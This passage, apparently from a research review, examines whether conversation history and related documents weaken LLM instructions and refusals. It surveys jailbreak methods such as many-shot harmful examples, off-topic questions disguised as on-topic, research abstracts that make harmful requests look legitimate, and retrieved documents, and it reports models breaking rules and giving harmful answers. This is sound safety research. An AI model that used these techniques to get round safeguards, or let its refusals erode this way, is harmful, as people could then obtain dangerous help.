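In a smaller check in the same paper, however, the model could state the rule in only 3 of the 13 cases where it broke it. The check scored 70 answers separately for following the rule and for completing the task. Gemini accounted for seven of the violations and did not state the rule in any of them, although it had done so in 43 of its 47 failures in the main test. Zhu and Yuan do not explain the difference. Some of the failed probes may have been refusals to answer, but the result should lower confidence in the 88.6% figure.

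That check also found 17 answers that obeyed the rule and failed only at the task. The main score counts such answers as failures, so some of the 79 may not have been violations. The breakdown by type of rule also has problems. GPT-5.4-mini's five scores average 89.0%, but its overall score is 98.4%, so the claim that models have more trouble with exact formats and numbers than with personas or facts needs another test.

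The general finding probably still holds for some models. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a study of conversations in which models develop ideas under fixed constraints, also reports that some models restate a constraint when asked but keep breaking it. In that study, adherence under pressure levelled off after the second turn, which is closer to the nearly flat average in StateTrack-Bench than to Mistral's long decline.

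The two studies may disagree about decline partly because Gamage set eight rules at once, while Zhu and Yuan set only one. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested constraints taken from real conversations and found that models followed them less well as the conversation went on. The decline was larger when models had to follow several constraints at once, with accuracy falling by more than 40%. A developer with a long list of rules can probably expect results closer to Gamage's.

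One failure in StateTrack-Bench looks a lot like the bank's problem. A user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product over $50, and eight turns later it recommended $349 headphones. The rule was about content and covered one act within a wider subject, and the model broke it while giving ordinary shopping advice. However, this is a single example without a control.

### Restrictions on subject matter

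Developers often restrict an assistant to one subject, which is a broader rule than the bank's. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) tested this with banking assistants by inserting off-topic questions into otherwise on-topic conversations. GPT-4-Turbo turned away 74.0% of the off-topic questions written by GPT-4, but only 52.5% of those written by human experts. For Mixtral-Instruct, the figures were 47.3% and 5.0%. The experts' questions were closer in meaning to the preceding turn. In a conversation about a flight to Miami, for example, a question about the best beaches near Miami is harder to recognise as off-topic than a request for a good book.

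These models are old. The experts' questions were also more likely to touch a topic that the instructions expressly prohibited, or to violate an instruction about tone, so closeness wasn't the only thing that made them harder. More importantly, the comparison changed the question, not the text before it, so it doesn't measure $D$.

Sreedhar and colleagues found that nearly all their models became easier to distract in longer conversations. Those conversations were about the assistant's task throughout, so the longer ones also contained more task-related text.

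In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of the same kind of restriction. They set up 21 assistants for purposes such as banking and booking medical appointments, and asked them exam questions on unrelated subjects. They then had a language model reword each question to look like part of the assistant's job, while keeping the content the same. Llama-3.3 70B refused 69.7% of the plain questions and 4.2% of the reworded ones. GPT-5's refusal rate fell from 98.4% to 63.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed, refusing at least 95% of both kinds. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused more of the reworded questions (78.0%) than the plain ones (7.9%).

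The rewording disguises the request, so these figures measure how well models detect misleading requests. In a smaller experiment from the same paper, closer to the bank's case, Lei and colleagues put varying numbers of ordinary banking questions before an off-topic question to a banking assistant. Llama and Phi-4 refused less often as the number of banking questions grew. Gemma and Mistral started from much higher refusal rates and changed their answer in about 3% to 6% of cases. Qwen-3 refused about 99% of the time regardless. The paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about whether these questions were plain or reworded. In a repeat with the other version, Gemma's refusals weakened most and Qwen-3's again changed little.

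Harmless questions about the permitted subject can weaken a restriction in some models, though Lei and colleagues did not compare them with unrelated text of the same length. That comparison is harder to set up here than in the bank's test, because if an assistant may talk only about banking, twenty turns about gardening already break the rule. A tester would have to use something the rule allows, such as small talk, or put the unrelated text in a document that the assistant never has to discuss.

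An actual violation weakened the restriction far more. In a test with a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered a single disguised one. Gemma-3 27B still refused nearly all the plain questions, but became much worse at refusing disguised ones.

In the secret-keeping test where Han found GPT models weak, the restriction covered particular facts. In some conversations, the model helped answer an email containing a credit card number, phone number or address, and the user had asked it to leave such details out of the reply. In others, the secret was a health problem, an exam result or a family's finances. GPT-4o's scores fell on five of the study's nine tasks as conversations got longer. But the email itself contained the restricted information, and the request for a reply gave the model a reason to use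 it, as if the bank's customer had pasted in a list of recommended funds and asked for a summary. The task is therefore useful for testing privacy, but we can learn little from it about the effect of harmless text that is only related to a secret.

### A forbidden word

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, changed the text in the way that $D$ requires. They told nine open models not to mention a particular word. One prompt, for example, introduces travel in Paris and rules out the Eiffel Tower. They then added up to 1,024 tokens of either text on the same topic that left out the word, grammatical filler with little content, or repeated surrounding material. Finally, they measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next, which rose most after text on the same topic, less after filler and least after repetition.

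This is the best evidence so far that closeness to the restricted subject matters in itself, but it comes from conditions quite unlike those of the bank's assistant. The models included GPT-2 Small and other old or very small ones, several of which had no training in following instructions. The largest modern model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or none of the effect, and sometimes the opposite. A rise in the probability of one word also may not change what a model says in a full answer.

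There is also the question of what related text does to the instruction. Text about Paris makes "Eiffel" more probable even if nobody has banned the word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instruction lowers the word's probability from 8% to 1% after filler, and from 40% to 5% after text about Paris. The word is five times as likely to slip out after the text about Paris, but the instruction has cut its probability to an eighth in both cases. Mann and colleagues define a score that separates the two effects:

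$$S = \log p(\text{word} \mid \text{no instruction}) - \log p(\text{word} \mid \text{instruction})$$

with the same added text on both sides. If $S$ is smaller after related text than after filler, the instruction itself has become weaker. If $S$ stays the same, the instruction works as well as before but has more to hold back. They ran the condition without an instruction, but their main comparison of the three kinds of text uses a different measure, so it doesn't show which of these happened. The bank would see more violations either way, though it might choose a different remedy.

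*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found no consistent sign that banning a word makes a model more likely to use it. The title, which might suggest such an effect, refers to the finding that people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Researchers could still detect a banned concept in a model's internal activity, but less strongly than a concept the text had simply mentioned.

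### Hundreds of turns with nothing lost

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, found that models retained their initial instructions through long, noisy conversations, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They gave each model 12 facts and rules at the start, such as a project's codename or an order never to reveal a key. Every later turn added 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of which contradicted the facts. GPT-4o still had all 12 right when the researchers stopped after 142 turns, and a DeepSeek model had them right after 200. When the user tried to change the codename partway through, GPT-4o pointed out the original one and asked for clarification.

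This test and StateTrack-Bench measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show that unrelated text is harmless and related text is not. Ma and Liu mostly asked for summaries of the conversation, and a good summary repeats the facts, so the model's replies placed a fresh copy of them near the end of the context at almost every turn. A rule such as the bank's isn't repeated in this way, because an assistant that never recommends a fund has no reason to keep mentioning the rule. Remembering a codename is also much easier than holding back an answer that the customer wants. Still, the StateTrack-Bench result is evidence against the idea that any sufficiently long conversation makes a model lose its instructions.

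### Close to the task, or close to the restricted subject

Limited evidence, mainly from two studies, suggests that task-related text weakens earlier instructions in several models. Gamage found an effect of 7 or 8 points in the two models tested with controls, though the result in either model alone could be chance. Lei and colleagues saw declines after ordinary banking questions, but these could be due to the length of the context. Gemma 4 31B in the first study and Qwen-3 in the second barely changed. The effect is plausible and probably depends heavily on the model.

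The only evidence about text close to the restricted subject comes from the experiment with forbidden words. That experiment used the right kind of comparison, but its models were far weaker than the ones companies use now, and it measured probabilities instead of answers. None of the tests with current models moved harmless text closer to what a developer had prohibited while keeping the length and the final request the same.

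The two kinds of closeness lead to different predictions for the bank. If absorption in a task weakens a rule, twenty turns about opening an account should be about as risky as twenty turns about fund fees, provided that each is the task the assistant is doing. If closeness to the restricted subject weakens it, the conversation about fees should be clearly riskier. A bank that compared only fees with gardening could find a large $D$ and still not know which explanation was right, because the conversation about fees is both part of the assistant's task and close to the restricted subject. Adding the account-opening conversation to the test would distinguish the two explanations.

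## Whether related text weakens trained refusals more than unrelated text does

Researchers have varied the text around trained refusals more often than the text around developers' rules. Most were studying jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model fulfil requests it would normally refuse, and some compared texts on different subjects. For a trained refusal, $D$ compares attack success rates (the shares of harmful requests that a model fulfils) instead of violation rates. If the request is for help with a fraud, the related text could be an encyclopedia article on famous swindles, and the unrelated text could be an article on birds.

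### Harmful examples

The best-known result comes from harmful text. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed models a long invented conversation in which an assistant fulfilled one harmful request after another, followed by a new harmful request. Five such examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, an early Anthropic model, but 256 worked consistently. For one set of requests, the success rate was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens.

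The effect followed a power law in the number of examples, $n$:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n)] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is large when the harmful answer is improbable. $C$ sets its starting level, $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra examples take effect, and $K$ is its lower limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $C$ is 8, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $K$ is zero. Each fourfold increase in examples then halves the left side. For a single request, the probability of the harmful answer would be 0.03% after one example, 1.8% after four, 14% after 16 and 61% after 256.

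Models improved along the same kind of curve when they learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, from examples. Anil and colleagues therefore suggest that harmful examples work through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduces the power law on Llama-3.1-8B. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that a single example of safe behaviour at the end of the context greatly reduces the effect.

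If in-context learning is the right explanation, the power law does not apply to an article on swindles, because the article contains no examples of an assistant complying.

Anil and colleagues found that the subject of harmful examples could affect how well they worked. When the final request involved deception, examples about discrimination alone had no effect, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. The examples therefore didn't need to closely match the subject of the request if they were varied.

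### The case for length

Kim and colleagues argue that the length of the context matters much more than its content. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, harmless questions and answers on general subjects, essays, or placeholder text in mock Latin. They then made one of 50 harmful requests. On Llama models, harmless questions and answers raised attack success at least as much as harmful ones, and mock Latin often did too. Mock Latin had less effect on Qwen models. Changing the topic of the harmful examples made little difference on any model.

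Kim and colleagues began their main runs with an instruction designed to undermine the models' refusals, which makes the results harder to apply to ordinary use. Under a neutral instruction to be helpful, the models mostly kept refusing, though attacks succeeded somewhat more often near the longest contexts. They tested the neutral instruction only with harmful examples. Their results therefore show that long harmless text can add to the effect of a hostile instruction, but not that it weakens refusals by itself.

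Attack success typically fell after its early peak and then rose again near the maximum context length, so a longer context was sometimes safer than a shorter one.

Harmless text may match harmful examples partly because harmful examples no longer have much effect on chat models. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had not yet had its chat training. Harmful examples made it more likely to comply and harmless ones did not, as in-context learning would predict. In the chat version, harmful examples had less effect and harmless ones had more. Meta, which makes Llama, had reported training the chat models to resist harmful examples.

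The larger problem for $D$ is that none of the harmless text was close in topic to the requests. Kim and colleagues varied the topic only among harmful examples. Their study measures the effect unrelated and meaningless text can have under a hostile instruction, but it has no comparable figure for related harmless text.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports a different pattern on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5. Attack success rose steadily with the share of harmful examples in the context, and harmless examples reduced it. If length were the main cause, the mix of harmful and harmless examples should matter much less. But these attacks also used images, so they don't directly repeat Kim and colleagues' experiment.

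### Documents about the subject of the request

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared related and unrelated text directly. Each of the benchmark's 1,543 cases pairs web documents on a sensitive subject, averaging 5,424 words, with an instruction likely to produce an unsafe answer, such as a request to summarise or rewrite the material for a harmful purpose.

All 16 models tested gave fewer safe answers when the documents were present. The share of safe answers fell from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o, and from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

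The scoring exaggerates these falls. Lu and colleagues ran each case with documents twice, once with the instruction before the documents and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. Without documents, one safe answer was enough. If Llama-3.1-8B had a 74.2% chance of answering safely each time, and the two answers were independent, both would be safe 55% of the time. The scoring rule would therefore account for 19 of the 61 points it lost. By the same calculation, it would account for 19 of GPT-4o's 33 points and 9 of Haiku's 12. The two answers are probably correlated, which would make the rule's effect smaller.

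Comparing texts on different subjects avoids this problem because every condition with added text can use the same scoring. Lu and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 families on 400 cases, with four versions of the input: the instruction alone, with random words, with documents from a different category of harm, or with its own documents. The added text was always the same length. All four models were least safe with the instruction's own documents, while random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. The type of text mattered much more for the GPT-4o models than for the Llama models.

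Taking the unrelated documents from the same collection as the related ones was a good choice because both sets were web text about sensitive subjects. The result therefore can't be a general effect of reading about something unpleasant.

Still, the related documents often did more than set the subject. Each instruction in the benchmark was written to fit its documents, and the model was supposed to answer from them. A model can't summarise an article's account of money laundering when the article is about self-harm, so some of the safe answers after unrelated documents may have just pointed out the mismatch. The related documents could also contain the requested material, in which case they would not count as harmless related context.

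Lu and colleagues tested length separately, using 200 cases with more than 8,000 words of documents. They split the documents into 100-word passages, ranked them by relevance, and kept the most relevant ones in each shortened version. The Llama models became less safe as the text grew. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then changed little.

They suggest that relevance matters more than length for the GPT-4o models. That is plausible, but the longer versions were also less relevant on average. The added length could have weakened refusals while the lower relevance helped preserve them, leaving the line flat.

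### Related documents that don't contain the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search tool finds documents related to a user's question and adds them to the assistant's context. The context can therefore include related text even when no one is trying to weaken a refusal.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without a set of five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Automated judges found no harmful answer in 94.7% of the sets. Even with those sets, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 7.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 3.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4o. It hardly changed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.3% to 0.7%) and fell slightly for Gemma-7B (3.4% to 2.2%).

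In the answers An and colleagues read, some models had used harmless information for harmful purposes. One model used a passage about countering climate-change denial to write a speech promoting denial. Others added harmful details from their own knowledge, although the researchers had told them to use only the documents. These added details are better evidence that a refusal has weakened, because the harmful content did not come from the documents.

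The figure for Llama-3-8B may include some answers that the documents did supply, because An and colleagues labelled a document unsafe only when both judges agreed. A document flagged by one judge still counted as safe. More importantly, they did not test the harmful questions with unrelated documents, so the rise could come from the documents' subject, the presence of any documents, or the instruction to answer from them. They also found that more paragraphs led to more unsafe answers, but adding paragraphs increased both the length of the context and the amount of related text.

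*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) added the missing comparison between related and unrelated documents. It tested five open models on 346 harmful questions with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with related documents that did not, or with random harmless documents. All the documents came from Wikipedia. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly, so a higher figure means the model provided more of the harmful information.

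| Model | No documents | Answer included | Related, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

On this measure, $D$ is positive for every model, ranging from 4 points for Llama to about 18 for Ministral. With 346 questions per condition, each of these gaps is unlikely to be due to chance. But related documents did not clearly increase the share of correct harmful answers compared with no documents. Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave fewer such answers with related documents than with none, and the small increases for Phi and Qwen could easily be noise.

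Three automated judges also rated each answer, and it counted as harmful if at least two said it was. By that measure, unrelated documents were again the safest condition for all five models. With related documents, the rate of harmful answers stayed at or below its usual level for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, rose slightly for Phi, and rose clearly for Qwen. Qwen may have given harmful answers from its own knowledge that did not match the reference answer, which would explain why its correct answers barely increased.

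The positive $D$ here is partly due to how the models interpreted the purpose of the documents. After unrelated documents, the models often declined because the documents did not contain the information, rather than because the request was harmful. For example, Phi-4 refused one question on safety grounds when it had no documents, but when it had documents about gardening, it replied that they did not cover the subject.

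When An and colleagues told models to answer only from the documents provided, unrelated documents prevented nearly all correct answers to harmless questions. Llama-3-8B answered 65.2% of ordinary factual questions correctly with retrieved paragraphs but only 0.3% with random ones, and GPT-4o fell from 70.8% to 2.9%. A low rate of harmful answers after unrelated documents is therefore weak evidence that a model's trained refusals are strong.

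Including harmless questions, as in the bank's test, would reveal this problem. A tester could also avoid the problem by telling the model that the text is background and that it may answer from its own knowledge.

This objection does not apply to the Qwen result because that result compares related documents with no documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser describe a question that Qwen refused when it had no documents. With related documents, it responded that they lacked the answer but gave harmful advice anyway. With unrelated documents, it responded only that they lacked the answer. This is only one example, and they ran the benchmark once, but it is the kind of failure one would expect if related text weakened a refusal.

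A company deciding whether to connect Gemma to a set of documents should compare how Gemma answers with related documents and with none. On this benchmark, Gemma gave fewer correct harmful answers with related documents than with none. Testing whether the subject matter itself has an effect also requires a comparison with unrelated documents.

### Requests that don't depend on documents

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave four models 80 harmful requests that could be answered without a source, adding harmless text related to each request. Attack success on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.7% with no added text to 58.8% at the most effective length. The rise was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B (23.7% to 42.5%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (23% to 29%). Mistral-7B refused less often as the added text got longer, but its attack success fell slightly, from 58% to 54.5%, because it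 became worse at completing the requests.

They then compared related prose with unrelated web code on Llama-3.1-8B, and the code had much less effect. This result fits poorly with their claim that context length is a main cause of the weakening, since the code was long too. The comparison is also a poor measure of $D$, because the two texts differ in form and a model may ignore a block of code.

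The main tests put the request first and the related text after it. In an ordinary conversation, the request would come at the end, and attack success on Llama-3.1-8B was lower the closer the request was to the end. The comparison between prose and code may not hold when the request comes last.

Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Gray Zone*, ran a small study with better-matched text. For each of eight harmful requests, they found the abstract of a real research paper in the same field. They then gave Llama-4-Scout, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini-3-Pro the requests with matching and non-matching abstracts. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 (complete refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

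Matching abstracts generally led to higher scores, though the pattern varied by model. One matched pair scored between 0.78 and 0.96 across the three models, close to or within the range the judge used for full compliance.

Unlike the other studies, this one used the same abstract as related text for one request and unrelated text for others, so a peculiarity of one abstract can't easily explain the whole pattern. The texts were also similar in form, since all of them were abstracts. Abstracts are short, so subject matter can have an effect without a context of many thousands of tokens.

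The main weakness is that Hung and colleagues tested only eight requests, though they averaged each score over three runs. The models also briefly discussed the abstract before receiving the harmful request. That discussion could differ between conditions, so the models' own earlier replies may have contributed to the result.

Closeness of field can't be the whole explanation either. Hung and colleagues also tried an abstract from outside the eight fields, and it weakened refusals across all eight requests about as much as the matching abstracts did, and sometimes more. A model may be responding to signs that the user is a professional with a legitimate purpose. A matching paper usually provides those signs, but other text can too. If so, related text would still be risky, but similarity in meaning might not predict which texts are the most dangerous.

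### When added text makes models refuse more

Added context can raise a model's refusal rate as well as lower it. Hadeliya and colleagues gave agents harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of text. With random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at moderate lengths, then more often near the limit of its context window.

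Grok 4 Fast refused less often as the text grew, but the size of the fall is uncertain. In their abstract, Hadeliya and colleagues report that the refusal rate fell from about 80% to 10%, but in their results they describe the rate at 200,000 tokens as half the original 80%, or about 40%.

The changes in refusals don't reflect safety alone, because both models also got worse at harmless tasks. Over the same range, GPT-4.1-nano's score on these tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. Grok was refusing less, but it had also lost the ability to do the tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the additional refusals. A model may decline a task because it can no longer make sense of it.

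These refusal rates come from random tokens, so they can't be used to estimate $D$. Hadeliya and colleagues compared related and unrelated text, but on a harm score, which measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest after unrelated fiction, then after related encyclopedia and textbook passages, then after random tokens, and lowest after descriptions of other tasks. On this measure $D$ is negative, meaning the agent did more harmful work after unrelated text than after related text.

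The harm score falls both when an agent refuses and when it loses track of a task, and the published comparison doesn't separate the two for each type of text. The related and unrelated texts also differed in form, since one was factual prose and the other fiction. Grok showed no clear ranking. The result is weak evidence that related text makes agents more careful, but it's a reason not to assume that $D$ must be positive.

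Better evidence that related text can increase caution comes from separate safety classifiers, which screen the input before the model receives it. Hung and colleagues had to exclude the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 series from their small study because these classifiers blocked some of the research abstracts, and the user got an empty response. The abstracts were harmless and related to the request, but they made the system as a whole stricter. A tester who measured only the final output might wrongly attribute the empty response to the model's trained refusal.

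An agent can also refuse too late. In Hadeliya and colleagues' study, some agents used one or more tools before declining the task. Longer contexts increased the proportion of these delayed refusals, especially for Grok. Counting them as ordinary refusals would overstate how well the agent was protected.

### Which disagreements are real

| Study | Models compared | Unrelated text | Position of added text | Result |
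|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3.1, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 | General questions and answers, essays, mock Latin | Before the request | Unrelated text weakened refusals under a hostile instruction; no related harmless text |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 families | Documents about other harms; random words | Before and after | Related text was least safe, with a small difference for Llama |
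| An and colleagues | Eleven models | None for harmful questions | Before the question | Related text increased unsafe answers in most models |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Five open models | Random harmless articles | Supplied with the question | Unrelated text was safest; related text was clearly worse than none only for Qwen |
| Shah and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Web code | After the request | Related prose had a much larger effect |
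| Hung and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini-3-Pro | Abstracts from other fields | Before the request | Matching abstracts generally weakened refusals more |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast | Fiction; random tokens; other tasks | After the task | GPT-4.1-nano did more harmful work after unrelated fiction; no clear ranking for Grok |

Kim and colleagues found that the topic of harmful examples matters little, while Lu and colleagues found that it matters whether documents are relevant to the request. Both findings could be true of the same model, since the apparent conflict comes from the studies testing different kinds of text.

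Differences in design probably also explain why unrelated text weakened refusals in Kim and colleagues' study but was the safest condition in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's. Kim and colleagues combined the unrelated text with a hostile instruction and tested lengths up to 128,000 tokens. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's study, unrelated documents gave the model an ordinary reason not to answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that long context alone isn't enough to make these models unsafe. Their evidence supports that for retrieved documents, but it doesn't rule out an effect at much greater lengths or in conversations where nobody expects the earlier text to contain the answer.

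Results for agents may differ from results for chat even when the added text is the same. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refuse less often when they act through tools, and that the size of the drop varies by model. Hadeliya and colleagues' agents therefore started from different refusal rates than the same models would have had in chat, and they had more ways to fail.

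Knowing which model was tested isn't enough to predict the effect of related text, because results for Llama-3.1-8B depend heavily on study design. In Shah and colleagues' test, related prose weakened the model's refusals much more than web code did. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, the Llama-3.1 models were only slightly less safe with related documents than with unrelated documents or random words. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's benchmark, related documents left Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers at or below the usual level. Differences in form and in the position of the request might explain why the first two results differ, but no study has tested that.

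Other disagreements reflect real differences between models, because each appears within a single study that used the same texts and scoring. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, relevance mattered more for the GPT-4o models than for the Llama models. Qwen was clearly less safe with related documents than with no documents, but Gemma, Llama and Ministral were not. Refusals changed in opposite directions for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, although the two ran through different online services, which may have added their own filters.

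Whether harmful examples still work better than harmless ones is unresolved. Kim and colleagues tested Llama models, while *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* tested newer models. The two sets of models may have had different safety training, but the attacks also differed.

For trained refusals, $D$ is probably positive in several models, but smaller than most of these comparisons suggest. Four studies compared related with unrelated text and found the related text riskier, but the designs of three probably exaggerated the difference. Lu and colleagues' related documents could supply the answer, Indira Saravanan and Fraser's unrelated documents discouraged any answer, and Shah and colleagues' unrelated text wasn't prose. Hung and colleagues largely avoided the first problem, since abstracts seldom contain detailed instructions, and they avoided the other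 two entirely. Their result is the best reason to think that subject matter has an effect of its own, but they used only eight requests, so the study needs repeating with many more before anyone relies on the size of that effect.

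## How a conversation's own history shifts later answers

In a conversation, the model itself wrote much of the context. By the twenty-first turn with the bank's customer, the assistant's input includes twenty of its earlier replies, and each one is an example of how to answer this customer. Language models tend to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so the next reply is likely to resemble the earlier ones. If the customer had instead pasted in a document with the same information about fund fees, the subject would be just as close to the rule, but the model would have no earlier replies to imitate.

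Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested how much models need their own earlier replies. They had four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer later user messages from real chat logs with either the full history or a reduced version. When a one-sentence summary replaced each earlier reply, the new answers were often as good as with the full history, and the median answer was about 25% shorter. With the full replies in context, models sometimes rehashed them instead of addressing the new message. One user asked for code using one method of data analysis and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that applied only to the first method, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when the earlier reply was removed.

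In the main tests, the earlier replies came from the logs rather than the models under test, so a model will build on whatever text appears in the assistant's turns. But Huang and colleagues measured answer quality, not whether models kept to a restriction.

### Refusals and compliance that persist

*Old Habits Die Hard* measures carryover, the tendency of behaviour in one turn to persist in the next. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B a series of questions and recorded whether the model refused each one. The questions came from SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, two collections of requests that a model might be expected to refuse. In one version of the test, each question was close in meaning to the one before it, and in the other the order was random.

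Their measure adds two probabilities:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{refused last turn}) + P(\text{comply} \mid \text{complied last turn})$$

Suppose a model refuses 40% of the time regardless of what it did before. The probability that it refuses after refusing is then 0.4, and the probability that it complies after complying is 0.6. These sum to 1, which means the model's last answer doesn't influence the next. A higher sum means the model tends to repeat its last choice.

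Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that a refusal persists with probability 0.7 and compliance with probability 0.8. The sum is 1.5. Subtracting 1 gives 0.5, the fraction of the first answer's influence that survives each further turn:

| Turns later | Chance of refusing if the model first refused | Chance of refusing if it first complied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
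| 2 | 55% | 30% | 25 points |
| 3 | 47.5% | 35% | 12.5 points |

Both chances approach 40%, and after ten turns the first answer makes almost no difference. This calculation assumes that only the previous turn matters. In the tests, answers two and three turns back also had some influence, but much less than the previous one.

The average sums for the three models were 1.57 on SORRY-Bench and 1.59 on Do-Not-Answer when neighbouring questions were similar, compared with 1.09 and 1.04 when the questions were in random order. The researchers conclude that carryover depends on the conversation staying on one subject.

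But sorting the questions could produce much of this difference without any influence from earlier answers, because similar questions tend to get similar answers. For example, a model with no memory might refuse every question about weapons and answer every question about tax. If it receives ten questions about weapons and then ten about tax, it repeats its previous behaviour at every step except one, and the sum is 1.9. If the same questions come in random order, the sum is about 1.

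The researchers partly addressed this by comparing Llama's answers to the same question after a refusal and after compliance. The probabilities they report add up to about 1.17 for SORRY-Bench and 1.05 for Do-Not-Answer. Both sums are above 1 but far below those in the main test, though that test averaged three models and used a larger pool of questions. The check doesn't fully isolate the effect of the model's own behaviour, because a question the model refused was probably more alarming than one it answered, and the alarming question itself could have made the model more careful.

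Another check gives less support to the claim about subject matter. When a question came up more than once, Llama sometimes refused it in one conversation and answered it in another. On SORRY-Bench, this happened with 9.7% of repeated questions in the sorted conversations and 7.7% in the shuffled ones. On Do-Not-Answer, it happened with 16.4% in the sorted conversations and 17.4% in the shuffled ones. So history can change whether a model refuses, but it's much less certain that a consistent subject strengthens the effect.

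The researchers also averaged the models' internal activity when refusing and when complying, and measured the angle between the two averages. It was between 34 and 67 degrees, compared with 6 to 14 degrees between correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Behaviours with wider angles generally had higher sums, which the researchers call a "geometric trap". But shuffling the questions left the angles nearly unchanged while the sums fell close to 1, so a wide angle alone is not enough to make a model repeat itself.

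Carryover can protect a restriction as well as weaken it. In the sorted conversations, the models refused again after a refusal about 90% of the time and complied again after complying about 67% to 70% of the time. The refusal figure is higher partly because the models refused most of the questions anyway and each conversation opened with an example of the assistant refusing. Still, if the bank's customer asks for a recommendation at turn six and the assistant declines, that can make another refusal more likely at turn twenty-one.

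We don't know whether twenty helpful answers about fund fees set the opposite precedent. These tests used only questions that a model might refuse, so "compliance" meant answering a questionable request. Explaining a management fee is permitted, and a model might not treat it as a reason to do something forbidden. The tests also leave out refusals by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest models they covered, because filters outside the models would have affected the results. The study did measure how those two models defer to a user's opinion, and the sums for that behaviour ranged from 0.99 to 1.40.

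### Conversations that change a model's character

A conversation can also change a model's general manner, and its willingness to do harmful things may change too. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Assistant Axis*, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer questions in its usual manner and while playing 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They then subtracted the model's average internal activity in those roles from its average in the usual manner, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its default character.

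The experiment tested what moves a model along the axis by having other language models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion of AI. There were 100 conversations of each kind, up to 15 turns long, with no system prompt. The models drifted slightly during coding and writing but stayed within their usual range. They moved much further from that range in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. All three tested models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three models played the user.

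The number of turns is a poor explanation for the difference, since coding conversations could run just as long. The subject is a better explanation, though users also made different kinds of requests in different subjects. Models stayed close to their default when a user wanted a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit. They drifted when a user pressed them to describe their inner experience, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed something painful.

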